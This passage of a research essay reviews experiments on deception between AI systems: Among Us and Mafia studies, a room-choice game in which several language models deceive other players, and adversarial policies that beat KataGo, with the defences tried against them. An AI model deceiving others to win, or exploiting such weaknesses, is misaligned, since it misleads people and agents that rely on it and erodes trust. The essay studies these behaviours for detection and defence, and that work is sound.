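| Zhang and Sarkar | Level 10, with the opponent's level given | Ninth |
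| Sohail and colleagues | Level 3 | Second |
| Lin and Hou | Level 5 | First |
| You and colleagues | Fifth-order questions | No equivalent, because the reader isn't playing against anyone |

Levels 1 to 4 of the poker scale require a player only to predict the opponent's behaviour, which a zero-order agent can do. A poker player at level 5 has therefore shown less recursion than a rock-paper-scissors player at level 3.

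## Deception between AI systems of unequal capability

In the simulations, the deceiver can work out what its victim will infer because a programmer gave it more depth and a suitable model of the victim. Nobody arranges this for two AI systems that meet in a negotiation or a game. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, presents the simulations as a step towards detecting and preventing deceptive AI. Concluding from them that more capable AI systems can mislead less capable ones requires four premises:

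1. The more capable system recurses more deeply.
2. It has an accurate model of the less capable system.
3. The two systems' interests conflict.
4. The less capable system has no other protection.

Each of these can be false while the others are true.

### Capability, depth and an accurate model

The same language model can show very different depths of theory of mind. Lin and Hou's poker players were all copies of one model, but only those with a file for notes recorded what their opponents might be thinking. Players bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold in 18% of hands with notes and strategy advice, 12% with only notes, and none without notes. They bluffed without regard to the opponent in 14% to 25% of hands in all four conditions.

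The zero may partly reflect the lack of notes to grade. The experiment also can't show whether players that model their opponents have an advantage over players that don't, because all three players in a session had the same equipment, so players with notes never faced players without them.

A deeper system also needs the right model of the weaker one. Alon names this as one of two major problems the simulations uncovered. The other is how to match one's depth of reasoning to the opponent and the situation. Language models often lack an accurate picture of the other party. When Li and colleagues asked a language model to name a negotiating partner's top priority, it was right only about half the time.

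### Agents that learned to deceive in a hidden-role game

In 2022, Aitchison and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their agents learn from the other players' actual predictions during training. In their rescue game, one red player hunted a general, four blue players tried to rescue him, and one green player harvested wood. Only red could receive the bonus for misleading others about its role. The researchers limited red's theory of mind to second order, citing de Weerd and colleagues' finding that deeper recursion adds little.

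Blue players assigned an average probability of 62% to players' true roles when red had trained with the bonus, and 71% when it had not. A blue player who ignored everything it saw and used only the number of players in each role would have averaged 66%. Training red with the bonus seems to have made blue's guesses less accurate than if blue had seen nothing, but the margin of error is 8 percentage points, so this is uncertain.

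These false beliefs raised red's average score only slightly, from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where losing the general scores −10 and killing him scores 10. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the deceptive players but still found one. Red also had an advantage unrelated to depth, because it could see the role of every player in view and blue could not.

Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, but green learned to deceive even though it never received one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, so green had to hide its identity to avoid being shot by blue.

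### Deceiving and detecting in party games

Researchers now often test deception by having language models play party games in which some players hide their roles. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that players in Among Us can compare one another's statements with what they saw, while players in Mafia have no way to check them.

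In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while impostors try to kill them, and the players can vote to eliminate a suspect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is:

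E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

Here R_i is the impostor's rating and R_c is the crewmates' average rating. An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates should win 76% of the time.

Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings as impostors than other models. As crewmates, smaller models and models without reasoning training did about as well as the leading ones. In another 400 games with just two models, the larger, Llama 3.3, did better as an impostor and the smaller, Phi-4, did better as a crewmate. The researchers conclude that progress in AI has improved deception more than its detection.

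The ratings are based on who wins rather than on what players believe. Impostors can win by killing efficiently, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks. A crewmate has four teammates, whose mistakes can cancel out its good judgement, while an impostor has only one teammate. Crewmate ratings might therefore differ less between models even if detection had improved as much as deception.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified Mafia to separate these skills. Their version has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso kills one villager, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the remaining villager decides the game and would be right half the time by guessing.

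Costa and Vicente tested ten models in 14,000 games. To test a model in one role, they had copies of another model play the other two. They used five models for these other roles, so each percentage below comes from 500 games.

| Model | Wins as mafioso (deceiving) | Wins as villager (detecting) | Wins as detective (informing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
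| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

The three largest models won more often as mafioso than any other model, though Grok 3 Mini was close behind. Success at detecting the mafioso was less closely related to general capability. Grok 3 Mini, a lightweight model, was the best villager by a wide margin, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than models small enough to run on a home computer.

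The games between unequal models don't show that weak models are the easiest to mislead. When Mistral 7B played both the detective and the villager, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 of 100 games as mafioso, Claude Sonnet 4 won 50, DeepSeek V3.1 won 51 and Mistral itself won 54. These differences are small enough to be chance. Against a detective and villager played by Grok 3 Mini, the same four models won 15, 19, 20 and 2 games. The stronger deceivers therefore did clearly better than Mistral only when their opponents were capable.

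Costa and Vicente's formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p, suggests an explanation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at informing, and v is the villager's skill at detecting. If v is close to zero, the villager's vote hardly depends on the arguments, and the mafioso wins about half the time regardless of m. A clever argument therefore has little influence on a weak model that can barely follow it.

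The formula also implies that villagers who are better at what Costa and Vicente call detection are easier to mislead when the mafioso argues better than the detective. If m − d = 0.5, for example, a more attentive villager with v = 2 votes wrongly 73% of the time, and one with v = 0.5 only 56% of the time. This implication is uncertain because the formula fits the results least well where it predicts many mafia wins.

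A villager who votes against the detective may believe the mafioso, lack information, or just be guessing. Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role in 70% of its games as detective. Speaking order also mattered, with mafiosos winning 41% of games when they spoke last, compared with 35% overall.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, then had GPT-4-Turbo try to pick out the mafia players from the transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo did worse on these games than on games between people, so Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives more effectively than people do. GPT-4-Turbo may instead have done worse because innocent and guilty players sound more alike when the same model writes for both. It also wasn't a player, so its errors do not show that GPT-4o misled its opponents.

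As models become more generally capable, they seem to improve more reliably at deceiving than at detecting deception. Most of the evidence comes from models released by 2025, though, and detection may improve once developers train for it.

None of these experiments varies depth of recursion and general capability separately. A stronger model may know more, argue more fluently and follow the game better, as well as reason more deeply about other players. So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, illustrates the problem. A player must eventually betray its allies to win. The essay *So Long Sucker* describes an experiment from January 2026 in which four language models played it. A commenter observed that the models were not closely matched, with win rates of 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The essayist agreed that one of the losing models, Kimi, had struggled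 to keep track of the game, which can make a player lose even if it never believes a false promise.

### When one model knows something the others do not

Models respond very differently when conflicting interests give them a reason to deceive. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had groups of four different models play a game in a version of Minecraft. Each player chooses one of four rooms, three of which contain food and one of which is deadly. A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players in the same food room score 1 point each, and three or more score nothing. A player in the deadly room scores −1. One player knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone knows.

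If each player takes a different room, three players score 2 and one scores −1, for a total of 5. If the informed player warns everyone and they spread out over the food rooms, the total rises to 6, but two players have to share a room. If the informed player is no quicker than the others to claim a room, it has an even chance of sharing, so honesty reduces its expected score from 2 to 1.5.

Casey and colleagues ran 392 games, in which eight models each took the role of informed player 49 times. They told the players to maximise their scores but did not tell them to deceive. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every game, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of games and the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra in only 6%. All eight models faced the same payoffs. A simulated agent that maximises its payoff will deceive whenever it expects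 to gain, but a language model's training may make it more or less likely to deceive for the same expected gain.

When the researchers told the informed player that the deadly room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's behavior changed much, and it still deceived in 76% of games. In a separate set of games with the same payoffs, training another model, Qwen3.6-27B, for honesty reduced its deception from 86% of games to 6%.

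Casey and colleagues define deception more broadly than misleading. They count silence as deception, although it may leave others ignorant without giving them a false belief. Grok usually stayed silent. The two strongest Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another player, which is closer to misleading because that player may infer that the room is no more dangerous than the others. Only one game fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge.

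The deception made little difference to the scores. The informed player had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this varied little with how it behaved. At least one other player entered the deadly room in 94% of games. Even when the informed player openly named that room, the figure fell only to 81%.

One reason may be that players often doubted honest warnings. Among players who received one, 44% of those who voiced doubts entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who did not. More capable models were no less suspicious, with Claude Opus 5 questioning 84% of honest warnings and Claude Fable 5 questioning 76%. The difference between players who voiced doubts and those who did not suggests that scepticism protects only players who can tell which messages to doubt, though it doesn't prove that the doubts caused the bad choices.

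Telling all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which one, protected them much better. In another 392 games with this announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped deceiving altogether, and Claude Opus 5 deceived in 18% of games instead of all of them. When the informed player was honest, somebody entered the deadly room in only 1 of 229 games, compared with 88% of such games without the announcement. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other players pressed the informed player to identify itself.

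This protection was incomplete, because Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive in most games. The number of games classed as false statements also rose from 1 to 42, nearly always because the informed player denied knowing anything. Still, the uninformed players became much safer without any change in their capability.

A weaker system can also get help from someone who inspects the stronger one. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier on Phi-4's internal activity while it processed examples unrelated to the game Among Us. When Phi-4 then played the game, the classifier scored a random deceptive output higher than a random honest one about 99% of the time. Deceptive outputs came mostly from impostors, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the role rather than deception. This defence requires access to the stronger system's internals, which an ordinary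 opponent would not have.

### A worse deal without a false belief

A party with less bargaining power can get a bad deal even if it understands everything. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in a two-player version of Colored Trails, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone, while the other needed at least one of the first player's chips. On those boards, the players were equally capable but had unequal bargaining positions.

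Both players start with 16 chips, and the shortest route uses 6. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each remaining chip earns 5. Suppose the independent player can take a shortest route and the dependent player needs one extra chip to do so. Without a trade, the independent player scores 70 and the dependent player scores 0. If the dependent player gives two chips for one, the scores are 75 and 65. If it gives ten chips for one, the scores are 115 and 25, so it still gains. The exchange rate depends on who can do without the trade, and neither player needs to have a false belief.

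The models did poorly on these unequal boards. Wyse and colleagues found that letting them negotiate enforceable contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. In one version, a player promises to pay for particular steps of the other's route, and the game transfers the chips automatically. A player that has too few chips to keep its promise scores zero. Such a contract can protect a weak negotiator from a broken promise even if the negotiator could not have predicted the breach.

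### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, a player can exploit a much stronger one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it normally searches through possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

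The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. They blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

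The second adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

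KataGo has a false belief about who is winning, and the adversary benefits from it. But both players can see the whole board, and the adversary was trained only to win. It learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgement without any plan to change what KataGo believes.

The adversary also needed little recursion. When looking ahead, it usually treated KataGo as a player that never searches, although KataGo did search in most of these games. Simulating KataGo's search in full raised the first adversary's win rate from 15% to 88% when KataGo searched very little. The second adversary was already so successful that full simulation brought no improvement in the range the researchers could test.

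A person can use the same weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

### Why one weakness can outweigh general ability

General ability describes how well a system does on average in the situations it usually meets, but an opponent who knows of a particular weakness can make an unusual situation common. Suppose a program loses one game in a million because of a certain blunder, which hardly affects its average result. An opponent who can provoke that blunder in 95 games out of 100 will win those 95 games. The opponent only has to play well enough to reach the right position, however skilled the program is elsewhere.

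Training a program against itself may never expose such a weakness, because both copies have it and neither has learned to exploit it in the other. Perfect minimax play would have no weakness to exploit, but Go has too many possible positions, about 10^172, for anyone to calculate perfect play.

A weak system is unlikely to find this kind of exploit in a single encounter. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and training the second adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. But a weak system may be able to use an exploit already found against another system. The adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

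### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary then lost nearly every game, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

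| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| More practice positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers in the table still captured rings of stones, though the shapes differed slightly. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next. Another attacker, trained against an earlier network from December 2023, instead tricked KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

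The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program won most games against every attacker from those rounds. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games at 512 positions searched per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes far less computation than finding it. An attacker that can keep training against a fixed defender has the advantage, so they suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness.
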